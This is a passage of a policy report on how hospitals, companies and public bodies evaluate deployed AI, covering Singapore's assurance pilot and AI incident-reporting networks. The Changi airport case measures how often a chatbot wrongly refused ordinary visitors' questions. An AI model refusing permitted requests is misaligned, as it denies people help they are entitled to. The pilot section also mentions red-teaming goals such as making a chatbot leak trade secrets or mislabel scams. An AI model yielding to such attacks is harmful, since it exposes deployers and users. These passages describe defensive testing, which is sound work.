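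That account has several weaknesses. Just over half of hospitals answered the survey in 2024, and those that take testing seriously may have been more willing to respond. The hospitals that answered may also have differed between the two years, so the figures don't show that any particular hospital improved. In 2024, 15 percent said they didn't know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21 percent said the same about bias, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

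The survey also doesn't show how good the tests were or what hospitals did after a bad result. Duke could have answered yes about its sepsis model after testing it on old records, before the silent trial exposed the fault. The question about monitoring after launch was new in 2024, and 58 percent reported monitoring all or most of their models.

Hospitals have since adopted other kinds of AI quickly. By June 2025, nearly two-thirds of hospitals that use Epic had adopted AI scribes, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). A more recent paper is titled *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. The testing figures for 2023 and 2024 cover only predictive models. Staff can check those models' risk scores against records of what happened to patients, but to check a scribe's note, someone has to compare it with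 what the doctor and patient said.

### Which hospitals test

Testing increased mainly in certain hospitals. Chang and colleagues give these shares for hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy.

| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Customer of the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% |
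| Customer of another vendor | 53% | 52% |
| Small, remote "critical access" hospital | 59% | 59% |
| All other hospitals | 63% | 74% |

The small declines may be due to chance, since few independent hospitals use predictive AI. But testing clearly did not spread to them as it did to members of larger systems. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and those that had developed their own models were also more likely to test. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons Nong and colleagues suggest for not testing, including cost, a lack of technical skill and the belief that nobody requires it.

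The survey can't show whether the networks caused the growth among large systems, which are prominent in all three. Its questions on predictive AI don't cover network membership, and the kinds of hospital that test most are also the kinds that join networks. TRAIN's sixteen founding members were all large organizations that probably had the resources to test without it.

Unlike a practitioner network, a hospital system has a head office that can give orders. If one team of analysts tests a model on data from a system of twenty hospitals, each hospital can report that it has tested the model. A medical records vendor could have a similar effect by giving all its customers the same evaluation software. Hospitals that share an owner or a supplier would then start testing at about the same time without advice from peers.

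The networks' recent programs also probably started too late to have caused much of the increase. Hospitals answered the second survey between April and September 2024. TRAIN had formed only that March, the same month CHAI became an independent nonprofit. The Health AI Partnership's coaching began in August, and the Joint Commission guidance was still a year away. Earlier guidance from CHAI or the partnership might have had some influence, but so might federal rules that make hospitals responsible for discrimination by the AI they use.

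Later rounds of the survey could provide better evidence if the association added a question about network membership. Researchers could then follow hospitals that joined after 2024 and compare them with hospitals that did not join but were similar in size and wealth, used the same vendor, and had previously tested their AI equally often. A coaching program that assigned places by lottery could provide stronger evidence still if it later asked all applicants for the results of an actual AI test.

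### Testing and the uptake of generative AI

The same survey provides some evidence on whether caution and adoption go together. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that 31.5 percent of hospitals used generative AI in their records systems in 2024, and another 24.7 percent planned to within a year. Hospitals that already had predictive AI were 26 percentage points more likely than those without it to be using generative AI or planning to within a year, according to a summary in JUCM, an urgent care journal.

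Hospitals that reported less robust evaluation of their predictive models were more likely to adopt generative AI early. The researchers suggest that a hospital's records vendor and its budget for buying tools may influence adoption more than its ability to check whether those tools work. If so, hospitals do not necessarily build up their testing before they adopt newer kinds of AI.

This doesn't contradict the finding that customers of the leading vendor test more. Those customers could be ahead of other hospitals in both testing and adoption, even if the less careful among them adopt first. If a vendor offers a new feature to all its customers at once, a hospital that accepts it without testing will be using it within weeks, while one running a silent trial will still be collecting results.

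In that case, some of the slower hospitals waited because they were testing carefully, and the association would reflect those delays. But they may also have waited because they had no budget or because their analysts were busy with existing models. The survey had no question about why hospitals waited. Their committees' records might include the reason, since a committee that postpones an AI scribe until it has checked a few hundred notes would normally write that down.

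## AI governance professionals and Singapore's testing pilot

Companies often have good reasons not to discuss their AI systems with one another. Many compete, and a bank that admits its chatbot misled customers may be sued. But companies are connected in at least two ways. Staff who do the same job in different companies often belong to the same profession, which has its own conferences and exams. In Singapore, a government-backed foundation has also paired companies with outside specialists who test their AI applications, and has published accounts of the tests.

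### From privacy officers to AI governance

Privacy officers are a useful precedent for AI governance staff, and in many companies the same people now do both jobs. Berkeley scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). The officers described their job as preventing uses of data that would violate customers' expectations. This went beyond the notices and consent forms that were the subject of much of American privacy law, which critics thought weak and incomplete.

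Bamberger and Mulligan gave several reasons why practice had gone beyond the law. The Federal Trade Commission had become an active privacy regulator, with broad power to pursue unfair and deceptive conduct. Advocates and journalists publicized companies' failures. The officers had also formed a profession, in which they learned from one another and from regulators what a responsible company was expected to do.

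This is a good example of normative pressure, but a regulator reinforced it. An officer who wanted to stop a project could warn her superiors about the commission and tell them what other companies did. The nine officers were also leaders in their field, so their accounts are weak evidence about ordinary companies.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals, founded in 2000, gave many of these officers a place to meet. It has since moved into AI governance, and in 2024 it began certifying AI governance professionals through a multiple-choice exam. Such an exam can show that someone knows the main laws, risks and frameworks, but not that she knows how to test a chatbot.

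### What impact assessments cover

*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) describes what AI governance professionals do in practice. For the paper, the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with many corporate members, consulted more than 60 companies through a workshop, other meetings and interviews. A growing number of companies had put their chief privacy officers in charge of AI governance, although privacy teams were not usually equipped to do this alone.

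The companies had many practices in common. They generally assessed an AI system's impact in four steps, though not always in the same order. They decided that an assessment was needed, gathered information about the system, weighed its risks and benefits, and chose and tested ways to manage the risks. Many companies repeated the assessment at different points in a system's life.

Suppose a hotel chain wants a chatbot to take bookings. Its privacy officer could record the chatbot's purpose, ask the supplier about training data, and list risks such as leaking guests' details or quoting the wrong price. She might then propose that staff confirm any unusual booking. But to do this last step properly, someone would have to find out how often the chatbot quotes a wrong price and how often staff notice.

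The companies struggled most with the parts of an assessment that depend on this kind of evidence. Like the cities, many had trouble getting information from their systems' developers and suppliers. They also often found it hard to tell whether they had reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Berrick attributes this difficulty partly to a lack of standard measures and to the unpredictable settings in which some systems operate.

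Berrick recommends that companies ask suppliers fewer questions, find someone at the supplier who can answer them, and consider another product if necessary. Berrick also suggests that companies compare their measurements with each other. A professional network is well suited to arranging these comparisons, but if none of its members has measured the risk, they can only compare forms.

The companies took part anonymously, and Berrick does not separate those that develop AI from those that deploy it. The findings are therefore better evidence of which practices professionals consider normal than of how many deployers follow them.

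A profession may also affect which problems its members notice. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems to combat human trafficking, including police officers, researchers, technology developers and people from civil society. The interviewees shared a broad commitment to the cause, but their professions and institutions influenced which issues they recognized as ethical problems. Similarly, a privacy officer is likely to ask how long a chatbot keeps its transcripts, but may not think to ask how its error rate changes when customers misspell words.

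The profession therefore seems well placed to spread policies, risk lists and impact assessments, but less so technical tests. Red-teaming has a longer history in the separate profession of cybersecurity. A company might employ a privacy officer who assesses its chatbot and a security engineer who could test it by attacking it, but get little benefit from the engineer if the two never talk.

### Seventeen applications and sixteen testers

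The AI Verify Foundation is a nonprofit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency. In February 2025, the two launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organizations with 16 firms that specialize in testing AI. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the United States, Britain and Germany.

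According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the deployers included banks, an airport, a hospital, a drug company and government technology agencies. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for customers or the public. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and had to run on a language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound. The testers had to come from outside the organization and test the whole application rather than only its underlying model. They also had to run technical tests rather than only check that the company had followed its own procedures.

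Each of the 17 deployers began by choosing the risks that mattered most to it. Fifteen chose accuracy, nine chose breaches of regulations or company rules, nine chose unsafe content, and only five chose unfair bias. One of those five was MIND Interview, which makes software that screens job candidates. Its tester calculated impact ratios by sex and race, which New York City requires in audits of hiring software.

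The testers used four main methods, and some used more than one on the same application.

| Method | Applications | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulating unusual but innocent requests | 10 | Inventing many kinds of airport visitor and the questions they might ask |
| Test data made for the application | 9 | Using past medical reports with known answers |
| Red-teaming | 7 | Trying to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal trade secrets |
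| Standard benchmarks | 5 | Checking a health chatbot against general tests for unsafe content |

Nearly half of the applications went through red-teaming, while fewer than a third went through standard public benchmarks, which can't include questions about a company's internal documents. Testers therefore had to find or write suitable test data, which was a major difficulty in 13 of the 17 cases.

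Many of the tests took the deployer and the tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. A large company could easily spare this much staff time. A small one might also be able to, if it had an expert who could judge the answers.

Most pairs used a language model to grade the application's answers, because people could not read enough of them. Most also used human reviewers, often to check the grading. Even a standard measure could mislead someone who did not know exactly what it measured. For example, some tests of "faithfulness" check that the source documents support an answer, while others check only that the documents do not contradict it. If a road safety chatbot invented a rule that its documents never mention, it would fail the first kind of test but could pass the second.

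Templates convey this kind of know-how poorly, but the pilot had deployers work with people who had run such tests before.

### A hospital's summaries of colonoscopy reports

AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes one of these pairs. Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had created an application that summarizes reports from colonoscopies and laboratory examinations of the tissue, and recommends follow-up based on American guidelines.

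The hospital worried that the application might get clinical facts wrong or depart from the guidelines. It also doubted the automatic score it used to judge the summaries. The hospital hoped to use the application on a large scale without having a person check every case, so errors could go unnoticed if the score was unreliable.

SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the application on about 100 anonymized past reports for which medical experts had helped prepare the correct answers. It checked the final recommendation and eight facts in each summary, such as the number and size of polyps, against those answers. It also wrote the guidelines as a computer program to check whether a recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted. The work took the two teams about 30 hours.

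The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential but allowed the foundation to publish some of what they had learned. Sometimes the application gave the right recommendation even though it had a fact wrong, a fault that a test of the final recommendations alone could miss. Suppose either a large polyp or a high number of polyps is enough to call for an early repeat examination. If the application misread the size of a polyp in a patient who had many, it would still recommend the right date. If it made the same mistake with a patient whose only polyp was large, the patient might come back years too late.

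SoftServe also found that software seemed to extract facts much more accurately one at a time than all at once. The application extracted them all at once, so the hospital had a specific change to try. The test was flawed too, because SoftServe's program left out some unusual cases covered by the guidelines.

A hundred reports are also too few to establish that such an application is safe. If it made no mistakes in 100 representative cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 error-free cases, the number the pair mentioned for a larger test, the limit would fall to about 0.3 percent. But doctors would have to help prepare ten times as many answers, and the hospital was already finding it hard to get enough of their time.

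Regular testing would be even harder because the hospital had built its application on a platform that did not support automatic evaluation. The hospital would need either substantial new software or extra steps for its staff. The published account describes a careful test and several suggestions, but no decision by the hospital to change, restrict or continue using the application.

### How deployers used red-teaming

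The seven red-teaming cases addressed quite different concerns. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for Malaysian public agencies and utilities, wanted to avoid offending religious, racial and cultural sensitivities. Its tester wrote prompts specific to Malaysia and used them to generate further attacks. CheckMate, which runs a service that helps people identify scams, worried that attackers might trick the service into labeling a fraudulent message as genuine.

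Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, went through the most extensive of these exercises. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), the testing firm PRISM Eval made thousands of automated red-teaming attempts to map how the chatbot responded in six areas of content safety. Another company, Guardrails AI, simulated ordinary visitors, partly to find out how often AskMax refused questions it should have answered. The airport needed both tests because a chatbot that refused every question would do very well on the first.

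Deployers also had useful knowledge to share with the testers. CheckMate's application runs each message through several steps, and the testers refined their attacks once they knew how each step passed its results to the next. A deployer may know the software around a model well, even if it knows little about the model itself.

Testers are likely to miss rare failures unless they run a very large number of tests. In an essay for the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, estimated that testers need about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure that occurs 0.01 percent of the time with 99.99 percent confidence. This is too optimistic. If each prompt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the failure, the chance of missing it in 10,000 prompts is

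0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37,

or 37 percent. Testers would need about 92,000 prompts to reduce this chance to 0.01 percent. Only two of the pilot's testing firms ran tests on that sort of scale, and most used a few hundred cases.

Red-teamers can improve these odds by concentrating on likely weaknesses. But they then learn little about how often ordinary users would encounter a failure they find, because those users don't behave like attackers. A deployer deciding whether to fix a product or withdraw it would want to know how bad the failure is and how common it would be.

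Public bodies have organized some similar exercises outside the pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which five organizations submitted seven applications for testing, including red-teaming. In Singapore, IMDA has run a red-teaming challenge since 2024. At first, participants from nine Asian countries looked for harmful stereotypes in language models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that a later event had more than 80 participants from 14 countries and focused on applications that leak data.

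These exercises are good evidence that some organizations will let outsiders attack their AI applications if somebody else arranges it, but weaker evidence that deployers have learned to run such attacks themselves. The Singapore pilot required an external tester, so a company could complete it without having anyone on staff who could repeat the attack after the next update.

### Confidential results and commercial testers

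IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, which would otherwise have risked showing their failures to a government agency. But the organizers therefore can't report how many applications failed, how serious the faults were or how many deployers fixed them. The pilot provides strong evidence that companies tested their applications, but almost no evidence that they changed them as a result.

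Most of the tests also came too late to prevent a launch. Nine of the applications were already in full use, seven were in use by a limited group, and one was still in testing. The results could still have led a deployer to repair or withdraw an application, or to keep it from a wider group. However, withdrawing a product that people rely on is usually harder than delaying its launch.

The deployers volunteered, so they were probably more interested in testing than other companies, or more confident about their applications. The pilot had no comparison group of similar companies that wanted to join and could not. Some of the 17 deployers might have hired a tester that year without the pilot.

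The testers had a commercial interest in the pilot, because they sell outside testing and one of the pilot's stated aims was to lay the foundations for a market in it. A published case study could help the tester win customers and could make the deployer look responsible. Neither the tester nor the deployer had much reason to publicize a test that found nothing useful or an application that should never have gone into use.

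The tests can still have value, and testing firms' salespeople could spread evaluation much as Lederle's salespeople spread tetracycline. But they might spread whichever tests are easiest to sell, and a deployer with no expertise may be unable to tell a thorough test from a weak one with an impressive report.

To deal with this problem, some participants wanted an accreditation scheme for testers and standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. The organizers could begin checking whether testers agree, at fairly low cost, by giving two firms the same application and asking both to assess the same risk. Changi Airport had two testers in the pilot, but they did different jobs.

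### Later rounds and the banks' consortium

The AI Verify Foundation has continued the work as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Its *Case Study Compendium* lists newer cases, including a legal search tool, a chatbot for children and young people, and AI agents for financial accounting. *CityInsights* describes how the property group City Developments Limited had its management chatbot tested for risks including invented or inaccurate answers.

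Two organizations from the original pilot, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS, appear again in the newer cases, each with a different tester. This is modest evidence that testing can continue beyond a single event. The systems and tests were different from those in the pilot, so the cases don't show that either company kept retesting its original application.

The sandbox also has some features of a practitioner network. Its participants were due to describe their experiences at *Making AI assurance work in the real world*, an event with a panel of deployers and testers from Southeast Asia. The AI Verify Foundation also holds networking sessions called the AI Assurance Exchange, including at two larger events in 2026, according to its *Testing Real World Gen AI Systems*. A company that missed the paired testing could meet people there who had done it.

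IMDA used the pilot's lessons in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of voluntary guidelines for companies. The version it released for consultation in 2025 covered invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and resistance to attack. IMDA plans to expand the guidelines in stages and acknowledges that more benchmarks are needed for particular uses.

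Banks in Singapore have a separate group, MindForge, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore set up with them and technology companies. In 2023, the group produced a shared framework of risks from generative AI, and it has since worked on guidance for managing AI risk in finance. The authority supervises the banks, so they have more reason to follow the group's guidance than a retailer has to follow IMDA's kit. But a shared framework is not evidence that the banks test their systems any differently.

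### What changed practitioners' behavior

Research on companies in general is much broader than the evidence from the pilot. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Most of the studies are about people who build AI, and the review excludes studies that cover only the public sector, so its findings apply only partly to deployers.

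In the earlier studies, many practitioners did not consider fairness or transparency relevant to their work. Those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Studies since 2023 describe more established procedures, specialist jobs and regular use of testing software.

Deng and colleagues say regulation and company policy played a significant role in raising awareness. European practitioners often mentioned data protection law, while many in the United States and Britain first took notice when their employers introduced internal rules or the subject drew public attention. Some companies created policies and jobs because they expected a future law.

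In two of the studies, work on explaining AI decisions also gained support inside companies once customers showed they wanted it. This is encouraging for networks of buyers, although Johnson and colleagues found that vendors could still refuse when cities asked for information. Vendors probably pay more attention to a request if they expect to lose sales by refusing.

The evidence for cause and effect is weak, however. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviewers can learn why people think they changed, but people may give too much credit to an official policy and forget a conversation with a colleague. Most of the apparent change over time also comes from comparing different people in different studies. In one exception, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a shift toward taking AI ethics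 seriously.

Greater awareness did not always lead to better work. More than 120 of the studies mention companies giving responsible AI less priority than other AI development. Some organizations in finance, healthcare and hiring formally required fairness tests but did not provide the experts or support to run them, which is a clear case of decoupling. Other practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding which ones suited their system, so a count of practices would overstate how thorough they were.

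The review gives some support for learning from peers, as one of its studies found that practitioners developed their skills through mentors, colleagues and communities of practice. But Deng and colleagues mainly recommend that companies encourage this among their own staff, and they do not estimate what networks between companies add. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies that qualified for the review, so they know the field well but are not outsiders to it.

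### Engineers who think the subject does not concern them

People who join an AI governance network are usually already interested in the subject, but they then have to persuade colleagues who are not. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at a technology organization whose governance team had prepared templates, training and step-by-step instructions.

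The researchers observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions. The data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One team filled them in afterwards to satisfy clients. When the researchers asked about possible concerns with a project, another data scientist immediately said there were none. The governance team had much of what a network could provide, including documents and patient coaching, but had made little difference to these colleagues.

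Nahar and colleagues thought that engineers might pay more attention to a surprising story about their own kind of system. In one of their examples, a company uses AI to schedule elevator repairs. The system gives low priority to an elevator that hardly anyone uses, but a disabled employee depends on it, and he is trapped inside for hours. The researchers built software that generated such stories from a description of each participant's project. The stories had to be surprising, severe and concrete.

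The researchers then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI. Each participant looked for possible harms from their own project without any stories, then considered a different kind of harm with the help of two stories. They were randomly assigned either the striking stories or plain ones of similar length.

| | Plain stories | Striking stories |
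| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Average time with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm found with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The participants who read striking stories spent about twice as long on the second task as those who read plain ones, and found more than four times as many new categories of harm. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for experience and earlier interest in the subject. Some of the extra categories may have come directly from the stories, since the software was designed to look for varied and unexpected harms. Time is also an imperfect measure of attention, because a confused person may take longer too.

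Seven participants had employers that already required such assessments, which makes their results particularly relevant to the profession. The three who read plain stories listed only obvious harms and routine remedies, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" The four who read striking stories thought more about the risks and their own part in them. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest how a company could have a complete set of impact assessments that nobody had thought about very hard. The five participants who were already advocates engaged with the task whichever stories they read.

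A network could give engineers accounts of real failures at similar companies instead of invented ones. These would be harder to dismiss as far-fetched, which is how one participant initially reacted to a generated story. But the most useful cases often embarrass the company involved, and a true story may be less dramatic than one that software wrote to hold attention.

Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read striking stories described changes such as checking training data more strictly and recruiting more varied people for data collection. Of the three who had read plain stories, one had changed nothing, one planned to use AI more responsibly, and one had passed on some ideas to a responsible AI team. People who had acted were probably more likely to reply, and the researchers did not check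 whether the changes had made any system safer.

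## Networks for sharing reports of AI incidents

Incident reporting is harder to spread than local evaluation or red-teaming because most of the benefit of a report goes to other organizations. The organization that writes a report already knows about the failure, and it spends staff time and risks lawsuits or bad press so that others can avoid the same mistake. By contrast, a company that tests its chatbot benefits even if nobody else hears about the test. Even when all the members of a network sincerely agree that everyone should report incidents, each can still wait for the others to start.

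### What a report costs and who gains

Suppose 51 cities use the same benefits chatbot, and one of them discovers that it gives residents the wrong income limit. For that city, the staff time, legal review and risk of embarrassment involved in writing a useful report amount to a loss of 40 units. Each of the other 50 cities would gain 2 units, or 100 in total, because they could fix the problem before it affected many residents. The group would gain 60 units overall, but the first city would lose 40 and get nothing back, so it doesn't report the error.

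A network could promise confidentiality, which might reduce the burden on a reporting city to 5. It could also share reports only with cities that submit their own. Suppose this access is worth 10 to each city.

| Terms | Cost to the reporting city | Benefit to it | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named report, open to all readers | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| Confidential report, open to all readers | 5 | 0 | −5 |
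| Named report, readable only by cities that report | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| Confidential report, readable only by cities that report | 5 | 10 | +5 |

The city files a report only if the network makes both changes. Even then, the benefit reaches 10 only if other cities have already filed enough reports. If each report is worth 2 to a reader, that takes five reports. A city would accept a burden of 5 to read three reports, worth 6, but not two, worth 4. A new network could therefore have good rules and still receive no reports. Its organizers might have to write up the first few incidents themselves or persuade several cities to file at once.

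Restricting access also makes each report much less useful. If only 11 of the 51 cities take part, a report reaches ten others and saves them 20 in total, instead of the 100 it would save if every city took part. The 40 cities left out may include those that have no staff to spare for writing reports and probably need the warnings most.

Cities could also gain access by submitting a worthless report. *Beyond Free Riding* (Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem in cybersecurity by judging participation by the quality of what members contribute. If one report gives a city permanent access, it also has no reason to write a second.

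The example leaves out professional pride. An official might report a failure because she thinks any competent colleague would. If that is worth more than 5 to her, confidentiality alone would be enough to get her to report. It is much less likely to be worth more than 40. Professional standards would therefore have more effect once reporting had less of a downside for officials.

### How aviation made reporting safe for pilots

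On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in northern Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for passing such details to pilots at other companies.

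The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in 1975 and offered to waive penalties for most people who reported. Most aviation organizations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust partly to an earlier study of near collisions, whose participants believed the FAA had manipulated or omitted their data. The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. After some minor changes, the same organizations agreed to recommend the new system to their members, and it opened in April 1976.

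NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before a report enters the database. They send the part of the form with the reporter's name back to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroy the original. The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or the suspension of a license on conditions that NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists:

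- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

Confidentiality makes reporting less risky, as in the example of the 51 cities, while the waiver gives the reporter something in return. NASA can therefore publish anonymous reports in a searchable database that anyone can read. William Reynard, who directed the system, thought such a system could conceivably work without the waiver, but in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* he considers the promise not to use reports against people essential.

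The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026, the total had passed 2.3 million. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports from February 2026, flight attendants filed 1,302, and mechanics filed 260. There are fewer incidents than reports because several people may report the same event. The reports also can't be used to measure how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many people made it without reporting it.

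Some reports have led to specific changes. After NASA passed on a warning about confusing markings at Los Angeles International Airport, an airport official promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. The FAA agreed to correct a navigation chart after another alert. These changes are evidence at the fourth level, which AI networks mostly lack. But NASA issued only 36 alerts in February 2026, and it can't order anyone to act on them. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

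Practitioner networks helped the system grow. The FAA says it became widely accepted largely because members of its advisory committee promoted it in their unions and professional associations. But a year earlier, those associations had refused to support the FAA's own program, in which the people reading the reports could also punish whoever wrote them.

AI deployers could copy the neutral recipient more easily than the waiver. Pilots value the waiver because the FAA can suspend their licenses. A city with a faulty chatbot is usually more worried about lawsuits, reporters and public records requests, and a regulator's promise of leniency would offer little protection from those. Aviation's protections also work best for near misses. Reynard points out that most incidents create no legal liability, while fear of liability often keeps people from being frank after an accident. An AI failure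 that has already caused hundreds of residents to lose their benefits would be closer to an accident.

### Members who read more than they share

Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) help organizations in the same industry warn one another about cyberattacks. Finance, healthcare and information technology each have one. If a bank receives a fraudulent email, it can send the details to its center so that other banks can block the sender. In return, members mainly get other members' warnings.

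Many organizations would rather receive this information than provide it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Sharing Threat Intelligence Sounds Like a Good Idea, But* describes a survey in which 94 percent of IT staff thought it valuable to share information about threats, but only 37 percent worked for organizations that regularly shared their own. FedScoop's *Industry eager to receive, hesitant to share cyber threat data* reports on a survey of 500 security professionals by the software company McAfee. Of those surveyed, 42 percent took part in sharing programs, and more than a third were hesitant to share even in return for other organizations' information. Both surveys are fairly old and rely on people's own accounts of sharing.

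Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019), in *To share or not to share*, studied 262 members of one such center. They argue that people share when they expect something useful back and share less when it takes too much effort, for instance because of elaborate rules for labeling and storing information. They also expect trust to make people less insistent on an immediate return. A network whose members know each other well might therefore need less strict rules about who can read what.

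Better figures are available for Automated Indicator Sharing, a free federal service that companies, governments and ISACs can join. It distributes technical details of attacks in a form that computers can read. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the number of items shared rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but one company's platform supplied 89 percent of the items in the collection open to all participants. Meanwhile, the number of non-federal participants had fallen from 252 in 2020 to 87.

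The federal collection had relied heavily on one federal agency, which had shared about 9 million items. After that agency stopped taking part in 2022, the number of items shared in the collection fell by 99 percent. The inspector general also asked 135 participants for their views. Only ten replied, all of them private organizations, and those interviewed found the service useful.

When a few members supply most of the information, the others aren't always free riding. A specialist security company sees far more attacks than a small city does, so it should contribute more. Still, the figures show why a network for AI incidents should publish how many members have reported anything, along with the total number of reports.

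Information about AI failures may also be harder to share than information about cyberattacks. A bank can pass on the address of a malicious server in a few characters, and another bank's software can block it at once. A city whose chatbot misstates income limits has to explain which model it used, what instructions and documents it gave the model, and what residents asked. Another city would then need someone to work out whether its own chatbot had the same problem.

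Legal protection for sharing is uncertain even in cybersecurity. A 2015 law encourages companies to share information about cyber threats and protects them when they do. Congress briefly extended the law to January 30, 2026, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that a House spending package would extend it again to September 30. A company's lawyers would have to recheck their advice as each deadline approached.

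The Department of Homeland Security has also created a new council for discussions between government and critical industries. Its charter omits the partial liability protection that participants had under its predecessor, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government must address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents. His members would benefit from such protection, so he is not neutral, but hospitals and AI companies also say that legal risks keep them from discussing incidents.

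### Where deployers can report AI incidents

In 2018, Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, started a confidential exchange for incident reports in October 2024. In July 2025, the Trump administration called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in its AI Action Plan. Members of existing ISACs can also discuss attacks on their AI systems.

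| Scheme | Who may report | Protection | Reports from deployers | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | No immunity from lawsuits | No published count in its founder's June 2026 review | Operating |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | Anonymous reports, shared with a trusted group | No count in MITRE's May 2026 update | Related work continuing in 2026 |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided | Undecided | None known | Under discussion in February 2026 |
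| Financial and state-and-local ISACs | Members | Depends on each center's rules | Number of AI reports unclear | AI role unclear |

The lack of figures for deployers is a serious gap, because a database can grow quickly from newspaper stories, court cases and user complaints without any deployer admitting to a failure. Such accounts help a city learn what might go wrong, but they usually cover failures that have become public, and they seldom explain what staff noticed beforehand or which setting caused the problem.

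In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the database's founder writes that he had hoped companies and governments would collect and share reports of their own incidents, but that eight years later this has not happened the way he wanted. For companies, he mostly blames legal risk. A court could order a company to hand over an honest account of how its AI system hurt someone, and the victim's lawyer could use it as evidence. He cites a March 2026 jury decision that held Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending.

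McGregor adds that many companies collect complaints, bug reports and descriptions of model flaws without calling them incidents. He recommends that in-house lawyers help turn this information into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. A company could learn a lot from its own failures this way, but the lessons wouldn't reach competitors or customers with the same AI system. The GovAI Coalition's incident response template has a similar limit if cities use it only for their own incidents.

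Anyone may report an AI incident, whether an attack or an accident, to MITRE's incident-sharing initiative. MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for membership in the group that receives anonymous data about other incidents (MITRE, 2024). IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) describes this as exchanging a report for membership. These terms give an outsider a reason to send one report, but it is less clear whether members have to keep contributing.

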